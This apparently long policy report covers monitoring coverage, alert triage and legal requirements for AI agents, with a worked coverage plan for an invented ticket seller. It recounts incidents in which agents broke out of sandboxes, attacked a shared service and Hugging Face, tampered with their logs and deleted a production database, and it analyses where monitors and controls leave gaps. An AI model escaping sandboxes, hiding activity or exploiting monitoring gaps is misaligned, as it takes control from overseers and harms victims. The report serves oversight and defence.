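Employees can move some systems out of sight more easily than others. A chatbot is easy to use on a phone, since an employee can retype a document or photograph the screen. But an agent that updates the customer database needs access to that database. Moving the agent to a personal laptop without a credential would remove most of the danger, while moving it with a copied key would increase it. No scan of company laptops could then find the agent, but the database's own records might still show the key in use.

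A company could test whether its searches lead employees to hide the agents they use. It would start the searches in randomly chosen departments and run an anonymous survey in every department before and after the searches. If the searches found fewer agents over time but employees reported using just as many, the searches were probably leading employees to hide them.

### Blocking, notices and approved tools

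All 27 Australian organizations blocked the Chinese AI service DeepSeek on government advice, but only a few blocked unapproved AI tools in general. Some turned off only particular features, such as agents, so that employees could still use a chatbot to draft text but the same product could not act on company systems.

Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves nearly as much risk as taking no special measures. The result depends on assumptions about how employees respond, which the model can't test. Unlike persuasion or warnings, blocking works on people who ignore advice and can stop an agent before it acts.

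Canale and Soulis designed their detector to inform users rather than block agents. When an hourly scan finds an unapproved agent, the user sees a notice that links to the company's policy and has to tick a box to close it. The notice returns after every scan until the agent is gone. They argue that most employees mean well and often don't know that a policy exists. But in Okta's survey, few of the workers who used unapproved tools were unaware that they needed approval.

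The experiment ran only on one researcher's own workstation, so it gives no evidence that notices change employees' behavior. People may just learn to tick the box when an hourly notice appears. The record of acknowledgment is also weak proof that anyone read the policy because, as Canale and Soulis point out, any program running under the user's account could create the same record, including the agent the notice is about.

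Offering an approved tool gives employees less reason to look for their own. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that this was one of the main strategies in the organizations they studied, and several leaders believed it reduced risk. But unapproved use continued after the approved tools arrived, especially where employees thought those tools lacked features. The study has no counts of unapproved use from before and after, so it can't show how much the approved tools helped.

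An organization also has to decide what to do with the systems it finds. In *Leaving the Shadow*, Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2021) used 35 interviews to profile 27 shadow IT systems and identified four outcomes after discovery: the organization phased the system out, replaced it, kept it under the IT department's management, or kept it under the business department's management. Some of these systems did important work, such as a sales team's customer database that one employee administered on a local server, and a GPS-based computer system that a waste company's local subsidiary had introduced. Removing either without a replacement could have disrupted the business and given staff a reason to quietly build another.

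All 27 systems in the study had already been discovered, so it can't show how many others stayed hidden or whether a gentler policy would have revealed them. It does show that removal is only one of several options. Employees have more reason to disclose their agents if the organization tells them this before a search than if it promises only to shut the agents down.

On this evidence, it is most sensible to provide a usable approved tool first and then block the kinds of access that could do serious harm. Some of the Australian organizations did something similar, restricting public AI tools only after they had a substitute. A notice can support both steps by telling employees where to find the approved tool, but no organization should rely on a notice to control an agent with live permissions.

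### What searches reveal about employees

Even a search that never reads content is a form of employee monitoring. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an hourly record of active agents shows when each person works with one. A manager could use that record to judge how hard someone works, a purpose unrelated to security. Limiting who can see the records and deleting them after a few weeks would reduce this risk.

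Researchers have identified agents from the size and timing of encrypted network messages, but similar techniques can expose what the messages contain. In one study cited by Canale and Soulis, researchers reconstructed 27% of AI assistants' responses from encrypted traffic. An employer that only wants to know whether an agent is present has little justification for collecting data that could reveal what an employee asked it.

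Employees can rarely refuse monitoring freely, so Canale and Soulis intend their notice to inform people, not to obtain consent. The silent trial they propose would also show how many false alarms the detector produces, but in France an employer would have to tell staff about the monitoring before it began. Some employees might then shut down their agents before the first scan. That would distort the count, but it would also remove some of the risk if they canceled the agents' credentials too.

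An organization can often learn what it needs without watching everyone. Permission records for a customer database show which programs can change it and reveal little about how people spend their day. For laptops, a random sample may be enough to estimate how common agents are. Checking 300 machines once, and deleting the results after counting the agents, intrudes far less than scanning 10,000 machines every hour. But a sample can miss an agent with a dangerous key, so an organization that relies on sampling has to look for such keys in the records of the systems they open.

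## How much monitoring coverage is enough?

For anyone to act on a harmful action, a monitor has to see it and flag it, and reviewers have to pass the flag to someone with the authority to respond. The chance that all of this happens is:

chance of catching and acting = coverage × catch rate × escalation rate

With 90% coverage, an 80% catch rate and a 90% escalation rate, about 65% of harmful actions get a response (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648). Roughly one in three gets none, although each rate seems high on its own. GovAI asks AI developers to publish similar figures, along with the delay before detection.

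Perfect coverage would raise the result only to 72%. If the monitor caught 52% of harmful actions, METR's average for monitors that could not read the agents' reasoning, perfect coverage would give 47%. An organization that already monitors most of its activity may therefore gain more from a better monitor than from wider coverage.

A flag that arrives after the damage can't prevent it, so the formula needs a fourth term, the share of escalated flags that arrive in time. If half do, 65% falls to 32%. That share depends on the type of harm. If the monitor reads transcripts only afterwards, the share is zero for a deletion that takes nine seconds, as the one at PocketOS did. The spread through Hugging Face's servers took most of 13 hours, so meeting OpenAI's current targets, which allow about an hour for an alert and a decision to pause, could have interrupted it. An hour may still be too slow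 for a skilled intruder. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) cites an average of 48 minutes for attackers' "breakout time", the time they take to spread beyond the first machine.

A monitor has several chances to catch harm that takes several steps. If an attack involves three sessions and each has an independent 65% chance of a response, the chance of at least one response is about 96%. But if all three sessions run in the same environment, a monitor with 90% coverage may see all of them or none. The chance of at least one response is then 88%, and extra sessions cannot raise it above 90%.

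### The same 99.9% with different gaps

Coverage in the formula means the share of harmful actions that happen where a monitor can see them. Organizations can't measure that directly, so they report the share of sessions or traffic that is monitored. The two figures match only if unmonitored sessions are no more dangerous than monitored ones.

Suppose a company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions. Of these, 10,000 carry high privileges, such as permission to change live systems, and 1,000 go unmonitored.

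| | Gaps spread evenly | Gaps all in high-privilege tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall coverage** | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| **High-privilege sessions unmonitored** | 10 of 10,000 | 1,000 of 10,000 |
| **High-privilege coverage** | 99.9% | 90% |

Even the 90% figure may be too high. If all the harmful actions happen in unmonitored tests, coverage in the formula is zero, and so is the chance of a response. OpenAI was close to this position in July because it ran evaluations without monitoring.

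Gaps in monitoring tend to cluster because they have common causes. One bug can drop every subagent's activity, and one exemption can cover every run of an evaluation. Gaps therefore tend to be concentrated in particular environments, while the damage an agent can do depends on its permissions. An organization should report coverage for each combination of environment and permission level, and show the lowest figure among groups with live permissions as prominently as the total. GovAI's proposal to report by type of deployment would cover the first half of this rule. For the second half, Charnock and colleagues usefully list activities to check separately, including subagent calls, evaluation runs, and work that touches sensitive data or production systems.

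The company should classify a session by what the agent can reach, even if nobody meant to give it that access. By that rule, the PocketOS agent's staging session was high-privilege.

Each percentage also needs its counts and its unit, because a session may contain ten actions or ten thousand. If the 1,000 unmonitored sessions were 50 times as long as the others, they would contain nearly 5% of all activity, and coverage measured by activity would be about 95%. Unknown agents lower the true figure further. A company that knows of only 150 of its estimated 180 agents can monitor at most 83% of them.

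### A thousand alerts a day

Wider coverage produces more alerts, and most of them are false. A monitor with a 0.1% false alarm rate that reads 1,000,000 sessions a day raises about 1,000 false alerts a day. If 10 of the sessions are harmful and the monitor catches 8 of them, reviewers get about one real alert for every 125 false ones.

The SANS paper allows ten minutes per alert. At that pace, 1,000 alerts would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Ten minutes is probably optimistic, since Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* reports that a thorough investigation takes a median of 45 minutes and an average of 75. The company would need 94 people at 45 minutes per alert and 156 at 75 minutes. Crowley (2025), in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, found that the most common size for a security operations center, the team that handles such alerts, was two to ten people.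 Most of these centers run around the clock, so only some of the staff are on duty at any time.

Many teams already fall behind on security alerts. In a Ponemon Institute survey described by TechSpective (2026), the average organization had seven people to handle 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. If those people split the investigations equally over an eight-hour day, each investigation would get about two minutes, so many must be cursory or largely automated. Lemon (2025) reports in the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* that false alarms remain the leading operational burden. Companies that sell help with alerts produced or sponsored much of this research. It covers security alerts in general, and an alert about an agent could take longer to investigate if the reviewer has to read hours of the agent's work.

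A team of ten that spends 45 minutes on each alert can handle about 107 a day. To keep up with 1,000,000 sessions a day, it would need a monitor with a false alarm rate of at most about 0.01%. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents stayed below that, raising moderate alerts on at most 0.005% of sessions. But Ellis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that the monitor ran a leading model at maximum reasoning effort and that its miss rate is unknown.

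The number of alerts also affects the other terms in the formula. Suppose the company makes its monitor more sensitive, which raises the catch rate from 80% to 90% but produces so many alerts that staff can investigate only 37% of them, chosen at random. Even if they escalate every real case they investigate, the result is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.37, or 30%, less than half the original 65%.

A second automated filter can work better. If it discards 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones, the share of real problems caught falls only from 65% to 58%, while the staff needed, at 45 minutes per alert, falls from 94 to about ten. Reviewers who see fewer false alarms might also make fewer mistakes and so recover some of the loss.

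### The case for each approach

Some would monitor every agent that can use tools, whatever its task. OpenAI adopted this as a goal after the July incident. The best argument for it is that people are poor at predicting where trouble will start. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that tried to break into the shared package service on 8 May because it could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet. The message board began four days later, when an agent asked for a missing protein database file. Neither agent had a hacking task, so ranking tasks by subject to decide which to monitor would probably have put both near the bottom.

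A universal rule also leaves no exemptions for people to forget. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% overhead, which is substantial, but an incident can be more disruptive. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The two reasons were the incident and signs that its next model might have critical cyberattack abilities.

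Others would match monitoring to risk, because a company with a fixed budget has to choose between monitoring everything weakly and monitoring some things well. Suppose a company runs a million sessions, 10,000 of them high-privilege. A strong monitor catches 80% of harmful actions and costs 20 times as much per session as a cheap one that catches 40%. Using the strong monitor only on the high-privilege sessions and the cheap one on the rest costs about 6% as much as using the strong one everywhere. If 95% of serious harm happens in high-privilege sessions, this combination catches 78% of all serious harm, compared with 80% for strong monitoring everywhere. If only half the harm happens there, it catches 60%.

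Developers already monitor some agents more closely than others. In Carlucci and colleagues' profile of a typical developer, classifiers that can block actions apply to the most autonomous kinds of internal agent. NHIMG, an industry site about the accounts and keys that software uses, recommends complete records for agents that can change production systems or make purchases on their own, but accepts summaries for low-risk assistants.

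A third group would rely mainly on restricting permissions and isolating tests, so that a missed alert matters less. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues that a monitor can detect violations but can't prevent them unless it can block actions, in which case it is itself a boundary. Restrictions also protect against unknown agents, because a database that rejects requests from unapproved agents is protected whether or not those agents are in the inventory.

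*The Two Boundaries* adds that gaps in coverage compound because agents take hundreds or thousands of actions in a task. If a monitor has an independent 99% chance of seeing each action, it has a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 actions. A single miss matters a great deal when one action can do the damage, such as deleting a database, but much less in a long intrusion, where the monitor can still catch the other steps.

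### Where they disagree

Monitoring widely requires computing power and reviewers, and restricting the systems takes up engineers' time and slows other people's work. In its first statement on the July incident, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". A month later, many workloads for its next model were still paused until they could move to more secure environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first, so the restrictions had evidently delayed some of that work too.

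Smaller organizations may not be able to buy what full monitoring requires. Tech Policy Press argues that no mature infrastructure yet exists for monitoring agents at the volume and complexity of companies' deployments. If so, a company that promises to monitor everything may end up with a weak monitor and alerts that nobody reads.

**Judging risk in advance.** The Hacker News (2026) describes an analysis of 25 million security alerts in which nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert that a system had rated low-severity or informational. The article treats this as a serious grading failure, amounting to about 54 missed threats a year at an average organization. It calculates the 54 as 1% of 450,000 alerts, but that would be 4,500; 54 is consistent with 1% of about 5,400 confirmed incidents. About 99% of confirmed incidents started with higher-rated alerts, so the grades were quite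 informative. However, the analysis covered only alerts that a system had already raised, so it can't show how well anyone could rank the risk of unmonitored activity.

AISI's incident shows how much risk can vary between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs but 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Based on AISI's counts, nine of the Mythos 5 runs involved such actions, compared with one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs with other models. These rates are rough because many of the actions came from one sustained effort. AISI learned of the difference only afterwards, so a risk grade should expire when the model changes.

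Missing safeguards are a better sign of risk than the type of task. After the July incident, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. These preliminary experiments suggest that an evaluation without safeguards belongs in the highest risk grade, even in a sandbox.

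OpenAI has been adding separate layers of control since its sandboxes failed in July. If two layers each have an independent 5% chance of failing, both fail together one time in 400. If both depend on the same faulty setting, the chance is closer to one in 20. Having more layers is therefore reassuring only if someone has checked what they share.

Full monitoring intrudes most on employees' privacy, and SecurityBrief New Zealand raised the question of whether organizations can protect logs of agents' reasoning, which may contain sensitive material. Restriction requires much less reading of employees' work but takes away some of their tools. A researcher may accept monitoring to keep internet access for an experiment, while an employee drafting a complaint to human resources may give up that access to avoid being monitored.

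### What the incidents and audits support

| Case | Monitor everything | Grade by risk | Restrict and isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PocketOS** | Too late, unless the monitor could block | Also too late, and a staging task might have ranked low | A narrower token could have prevented it |
| **OpenAI** | By its own estimate, an alert more than a day before the breach | Failed, because evaluations ranked below coding agents | Failed, through a shared service |
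| **Anthropic** | Probably a much shorter delay than 12 to 16 weeks | A test that staff believed was offline could have ranked low | Failed, because nobody knew the machines had internet access |
| **AISI** | Probably a shorter delay than three days | Failed, because the judgment dated from earlier models | AISI had allowed internet access on purpose |
| **Microsoft** | Useful only if it included an old test account | A test account could have ranked low | Removing an old application's access would have closed the route |
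| **Equifax** | Failed, because the device let encrypted traffic through unread | A higher grade would not have renewed the certificate | Separating databases could have protected 48 of them |

Restricting access works best when harm happens quickly and the organization knows the access exists. When isolation has failed unnoticed, restriction works least well, and monitoring may be the only way to discover the failure. Grades were wrong when people based them on an environment's purpose or an older model's behavior. Grading by what an agent could reach would have ranked the PocketOS session and Microsoft's test application much higher, but it would not have helped Anthropic, which was wrong about what its agents could reach.

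The table can't show how often each approach works, because cases where a sandbox contained an agent or a monitor stopped an attack early rarely become public. Even so, the available cases support combining access limits with monitoring. An organization should first remove access that agents don't need, then run at least a cheap monitor on everything it can. It should reserve the strongest monitor for agents that can reach live systems and for tests run with safeguards off.

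Some controls combine monitoring and restriction. OpenAI's coding tool has an optional mode in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permission, then blocks risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested from the July incident. Such a check can stop a nine-second deletion but can also delay legitimate work, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo.

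### A coverage plan for an invented company

Suppose an online ticket seller has 800 employees, a security team of six, and 20,000 agent sessions a day. In the plan below, (J) marks choices that rest mainly on judgment. The others follow more directly from the incidents and audits, although this evidence can't prove that any particular minimum is enough. Legal duties may require more.

| Environment | Minimum logging | Monitoring | Review time | Permission limits |
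|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Production** (2,000 sessions a day) | Instructions, tool calls and results, copied at once to storage that agents can't change | Strong monitor on every session | Page staff at any hour, and pause the agent within 15 minutes unless they clear it (J) | A narrow key for each agent, and human approval for deletions and for refunds over $500 (J) |
| **Staging** (3,000) | Tool calls and results, with the same protected copy | Cheap monitor on every session, with a strong one checking its flags (J) | Same working day (J), but an immediate page if an agent uses a production key | No production keys, invented customer data, and separate databases and backups |
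| **Evaluations** (500) | Everything, including available reasoning and network traffic | Strong monitor on every session as it runs | Page staff, and pause within 30 minutes unless they clear it (J) | No internet access, even through shared services, unless a named person justifies it; keys expire with the run |
| **Employee laptops** (14,000) | Commands and other tool calls, but not conversations (J) | Cheap monitor on actions, with a strong one checking its flags and any use of live permissions (J) | Next working day (J), or a page if live systems are at risk | No stored live keys; short-lived keys on request |
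| **Outside services** (500) | The supplier's log and the company's own record of each access | Cheap monitor on both records, with a strong one checking its flags (J) | Next working day (J) | Read-only access unless the supplier provides full logs (J); keys expire after 90 days (J) |

The logging column broadly follows RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, whose title lists most of what a reviewer needs to reconstruct an agent's work. Copying records immediately matters most for agents in short-lived environments, where, according to NHIMG, records can disappear when the environment closes.

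Suppose the strong monitor raises false alarms on 0.1% of sessions and the cheap monitor on 0.5%, and the strong monitor then discards nine in ten of the cheap monitor's false alarms. Staff would get about 11 false alerts a day, seven of them from laptops. At 45 minutes each, these would take about eight and a half hours of work, which a team of six can manage. If the team fell behind, it could limit laptop monitoring to sessions that use live permissions, but it might then miss an agent that found a key nobody knew about.

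The 15-minute limit in production is deliberately shorter than the 48 minutes an average intruder takes to spread. It is also shorter than a typical investigation, so most production alerts would lead to a pause, with about two pauses a day. That is acceptable if the company can pause one agent without stopping ticket sales. Six people can barely keep one person on duty at all hours, so an unanswered page should pause the agent automatically. OpenAI is building something similar for its evaluations.

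Monitoring alone would not make production safe. With 99% coverage, an 80% catch rate and a 90% escalation rate, the company would respond to about 71% of harmful actions. If agents attempted ten a year, about three would get no response. The company could tolerate three mistaken $40 refunds but not one deletion of its bookings database, so deletions need a person's approval however high the coverage is.

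Leaving conversations out of the laptop logs is the most debatable choice in the plan. It protects employees' privacy, but a monitor given only the agent's actions will probably catch less than one that also has its reasoning. The company accepts this limitation because laptops should hold no stored live keys. If a search found such keys on many laptops, the company would have to remove them quickly or start recording more.

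The company also needs one place to see whether each part of the plan is working. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency describes a "control tower" where managers can see which agents are running and their risks, costs and compliance. The ticket seller could start with a monthly page that lists, for each environment and permission level, the number of sessions, the share monitored, and the slowest response. Each row needs a named owner who reviews its risk grade whenever the company changes the model its agents use.

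If the company can't do everything at once, it should start by removing production keys from staging and laptops, since this reduces the possible damage even where nobody is watching. It should then monitor production and the evaluations, about 2,500 sessions a day. The 14,000 laptop sessions can wait until those monitors work and someone reliably answers their alerts.

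## What do laws and standards require?

Some US and European rules set numerical coverage requirements for devices, logs or trades. Newer AI laws regulate more of how developers use their own models, but none sets a minimum share of agent activity that must be monitored.

### A search every seven days

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, can issue orders that civilian agencies must follow. Since 3 April 2023, its *Binding Operational Directive 23-01* has required these agencies to search their networks automatically for connected devices every seven days. The search must cover all the addresses an agency uses under IPv4, the older of the two internet address systems. Agencies must also start a check of the devices found for known weaknesses every 14 days.

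The directive applies to a device "regardless of the environment it operates in", so it covers test servers as well as production servers. A system is exempt only if it has no physical connection, even through another system, to the agency's operating environment. CISA (2022) warns in its guidance that many networks described as air-gapped, or cut off from everything else, are only "logically isolated", meaning separated by settings. OpenAI's sandboxes would not have been exempt, because they were connected to the package service. The directive doesn't bind private companies, but they could use the same rule.

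A weekly scan can find an unapproved computer, such as the Raspberry Pi at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The directive also covers personal devices if an agency allows them on its network. But it doesn't require a list of software, and it excludes containers (short-lived packages in which programs run) and online software that a supplier manages. Agents commonly run in all of these places, so an agency could comply fully without a list of its agents.

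The 14-day rule is also weaker than it looks. It requires agencies to start a new check every 14 days, even if they have not finished the last one, but does not set how much each check must cover.

In June 2026, CISA (2026) announced another directive, BOD 26-04, which updates two others on fixing known weaknesses. According to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), agencies have 180 days, until 7 December, to set up a process that continuously identifies and tags everything the public can reach over the internet. IANS adds that many agencies had blocked the addresses CISA scans them from. CISA has ordered them to stop because the blocking limited what it could see.

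### Percentages for logs

On 22 May 2026 the White House budget office (OMB) rescinded M-21-31, the logging rule that most agencies had failed to meet. In the replacement, M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), OMB explains that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

The new memorandum requires a minimum percentage of each system's assets to be in the inventory, and a minimum percentage of those inventoried assets to have usable logs. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all assets that must have usable logs.

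| Level | Assets in the inventory | Inventoried assets with usable logs | Minimum share of all assets with usable logs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 70% | 50% | 35% | 18 December 2026 |
| **2** | 80% | 80% | 64% | 16 February 2027 |
| **3** | 90% | 90% | 81% | 6 July 2027 |
| **4** | 95% | 95% | About 90% | None |

*CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) reports that the deadlines run from 20 August 2026, when CISA published the technical guide that accompanies the memorandum.

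A system that barely meets Level 3 could lack usable logs for 19% of its assets, possibly including every test server. The memorandum makes no exception for testing. It rates each system by its weakest element, so good storage can't make up for poor coverage. But a test machine with a production key counts the same as one with no access to anything important. OMB wants the guide to emphasize an agency's most valuable systems, which helps only if someone knows that the test machine can reach one of them.

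An agency also has to know how many assets it has before it can calculate what share of them its inventory lists. The hospital in Altoona listed about 58% of the devices that inspectors found, which would put it below Level 1, but its own records would not have shown this. The weekly scans under CISA's directive could provide a separate count to compare with the inventory.

The memorandum is inconsistent about how long logs must remain immediately searchable. Its baseline is six months, but Level 3 requires only three. Level 4 requires six but has no deadline. Anthropic's review in late July 2026 uncovered an incident from April, so three months might not always be enough. Agencies must still be able to retrieve older logs for a year, though this can take more work.

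The most useful requirement for agents is that logs show which identity performed each operation and any change in that identity's privileges. This makes an agent traceable if it has its own account. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA's guide also includes a self-assessment that covers whether an agency can detect when its logging has degraded. That check could have exposed the Census Bureau's misdirected logs.

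### Every order, within five seconds

European rules on automated trading are much stricter. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017) requires investment firms to monitor all their algorithmic trading in real time and generate alerts within five seconds of an event. A second system must check every order for signs of market manipulation. OpenAI aims for its newest monitor to raise an alert within 30 minutes, which is 360 times as long, although judging an agent's reasoning is harder than checking the price of an order.

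Monitoring every order is practical in trading because orders reach the market through channels that identify the firm. If an employee secretly ran an unapproved algorithm through the firm's trading systems, its orders would still be subject to monitoring. Most companies have no single channel for everything their agents do, but they could create one for a particular action, for example by sending every payment through one service that records and checks it.

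The regulation requires more than alerts because a person can do little in five seconds. Firms must automatically block orders that exceed set prices or sizes, and must disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on. They also need a "kill functionality" that can cancel all outstanding orders at once, and compliance staff must always be able to contact someone who can use it. Such rules cover stopping a system as well as monitoring it, and stopping was a weak point at both Knight Capital and OpenAI.

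Firms have to test trading algorithms in an environment separate from production. The regulation's definition of production includes the databases that live trading depends on, so a shared database like Replit's would not comply. The requirement doesn't otherwise specify how to separate the environments, and it doesn't mention credentials. Better Regulation's *Article 7 Testing environments* lists the provision as applicable since 3 January 2018, with no known changes.

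ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published non-binding advice on these rules in February 2026, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. ESMA warns that firms may under-report their systems if they lack a common understanding of what counts as an algorithm. It also explains that a system is still covered by the rules when a person approves each order, if an algorithm chose the price, timing or quantity. Without a similar provision, a company could avoid a law on agents by having an employee click "approve" on every action.

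### Bank inventories and advice on agents

US bank regulators have long expected banks to keep inventories of the models they use, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. On 17 April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The inventory remains a core part of the guidance, but Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank could therefore follow it without listing any of its AI agents.

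The guidance is also not enforceable on its own. The FDIC, one of the regulators, stated that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Supervisors can still object when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a violation of law, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026). KPMG adds that the regulators plan to ask for information about agentic AI, so a later version may cover it.

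Other official guidance, such as the Australian Signals Directorate's, deals specifically with agents but is only advisory. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends testing agents before deployment and giving them their own identities. In February, NIST proposed a project on how organizations should identify agents and authorize their actions. None of this guidance sets a minimum for coverage.

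### AI laws and internal use

The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development that takes place before anyone sells an AI system or puts it into service. The Act does apply to testing in real-world conditions, which means planned trials outside a laboratory. It is unclear whether this would cover a test that was supposed to stay in a sandbox but got out.

The exclusion ends when a company starts using a system for real work, even if the company never sells it. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. A separate exemption covers systems that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that a company using AI to speed up work on its commercial models should not qualify for this exemption.

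The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside this category. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and the organizations that supply or use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

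The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and a code of practice describes how developers can meet them. Companies that sign the code agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Charnock and colleagues note that the code also requires independent outside evaluators to test models. But signatories define their own risk levels and decide which risks are acceptable, so they could conclude that internal tests need fewer safeguards.

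California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, explicitly cover developers' internal use of their own AI models. Both require large developers of the most advanced models to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send the state confidential summaries of these assessments, normally every three months, though California lets a developer set another reasonable schedule.

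Neither law covers a company that only uses other developers' models, so PocketOS would have had no duties under them. The summaries also concern catastrophic risk, a category meant for events that cause mass casualties or enormous damage. A developer could comply without reporting what share of its agents' activity it monitors.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with that part of the law, according to Charnock and colleagues. The auditor could establish whether a developer had met its obligations, but if the framework set no specific level of monitoring coverage, the auditor would have no figure to test.

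| Rule | Does it reach test systems? | Does it reach internal use? | Does it reach unapproved tools? | Number or principle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CISA directive 23-01** | Yes, unless physically disconnected | Yes | Devices, but not software | A search every 7 days |
| **OMB logging memorandum** | Yes | Yes | Only if the agency finds them | 70–95% of assets listed, and 50–95% of those logged |
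| **EU trading regulation** | Yes, by requiring separation | Yes | Yes, once they place orders | All orders, with alerts in five seconds |
| **US bank guidance** | Not for agents | Not for agents | Not for agents | Principle |
| **EU AI Act** | Mostly not, before release or first use | Probably, for systems used in the EU | Not specifically | Six months of logs for high-risk systems, but no coverage figure |
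| **SB 53 and RAISE Act** | Unclear | Yes, at large developers | Not specifically | Reporting deadlines, but no coverage figure |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Unclear | Depends on the framework | Not specifically | One outside audit a year |

### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws: unclear scope, checks that can't keep up with constantly changing systems, and regulators' lack of information. They wrote in January 2026, so the incidents later that year are a useful test of their analysis.

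The clearest example of unclear scope is the word "extensively". Developers in California and New York must review their risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, but neither law defines the term. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. The ambiguity does not affect the duty to send summaries, which does not depend on this word. It is harder to say whether running a model in a hacking test counts as "use" at all, since the model is not doing the company's work.

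In an earlier, more optimistic review, Stix and colleagues examined over 20 passed and proposed legal texts in 2025 and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public release. Laws in California and New York then defined the word as making a model available to a third party, which ruled out the broader reading in those laws and left internal use to separate clauses.

Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and modifies every day in February. If the company treats each change as too small to report, the system may be very different by March without triggering a disclosure. ESMA also warns trading firms about small changes like these, so the problem isn't limited to AI.

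The incident at OpenAI suggests that quarterly reports are too slow even without this problem. Only 60 days passed between the first note on the agents' message board and the theft of data from Hugging Face. The European code is better in principle, because it lists access to additional tools as a possible reason to update a model's report. But the developer has to know about a change and decide that it matters. Anthropic, for example, could not have reported its test machines' internet access because it didn't know they had any.

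The information gap is the best supported. Regulators often can't demand information about an internal system until they know that the law covers it, and they may need that information to find out. For example, a federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code and models, but officials would need to know which developers to ask. New York requires developers to register, which identifies the companies but not the systems they run internally.

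The confidential summaries don't include the underlying data, and neither state can verify them. Illinois's yearly audit partly addresses this problem, though an auditor may still depend on the company to reveal which systems exist.

Kwon and Casper also argue that internal systems produce no signals that outsiders can see. The 2026 incidents are a partial exception, since Hugging Face itself detected the attack. But the two organizations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing, so regulators can't rely on victims to report incidents.

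Closing all three gaps would still leave the problem of coverage. Even if a developer correctly classified its evaluations, updated its reports daily and gave regulators everything they asked for, no AI law in the table would clearly prohibit it from running those evaluations without a monitor.

### Did Europe's incident rules cover the Hugging Face attack?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* questions whether this duty applied to the July attack. The duty begins when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to a research model it had never released.

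The duty could arguably still apply. Kwon and Casper cite a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. They conclude that this would cover most models doing real work inside a company. But the recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test fits this exception, and that it never put the model into service in the EU.

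The code of practice extends incident reporting to a model's entire life, even if the developer never releases the model. But the code applies only to models that the Act already covers, so it can't bring an unreleased model into scope by itself.

GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. If OpenAI had already placed it on the European market, the duty to report its role would be much easier to establish. On the available evidence, the doubt about the research model is well founded, and only a regulator or court can resolve it. Whether a break-in must be reported could therefore depend on which of two models carried it out, even though the harm to the victim would be the same.

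California's SB 53 requires incident reports to state whether internal use was involved, so it does not depend on release in this way. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But as enacted, SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the agents' tampering with their logs would qualify.

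State officials have relied on general legal powers. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, weeks after 15 states told the company to preserve documents. Officials can uncover a great deal with these powers, but they usually use them after someone has been harmed.

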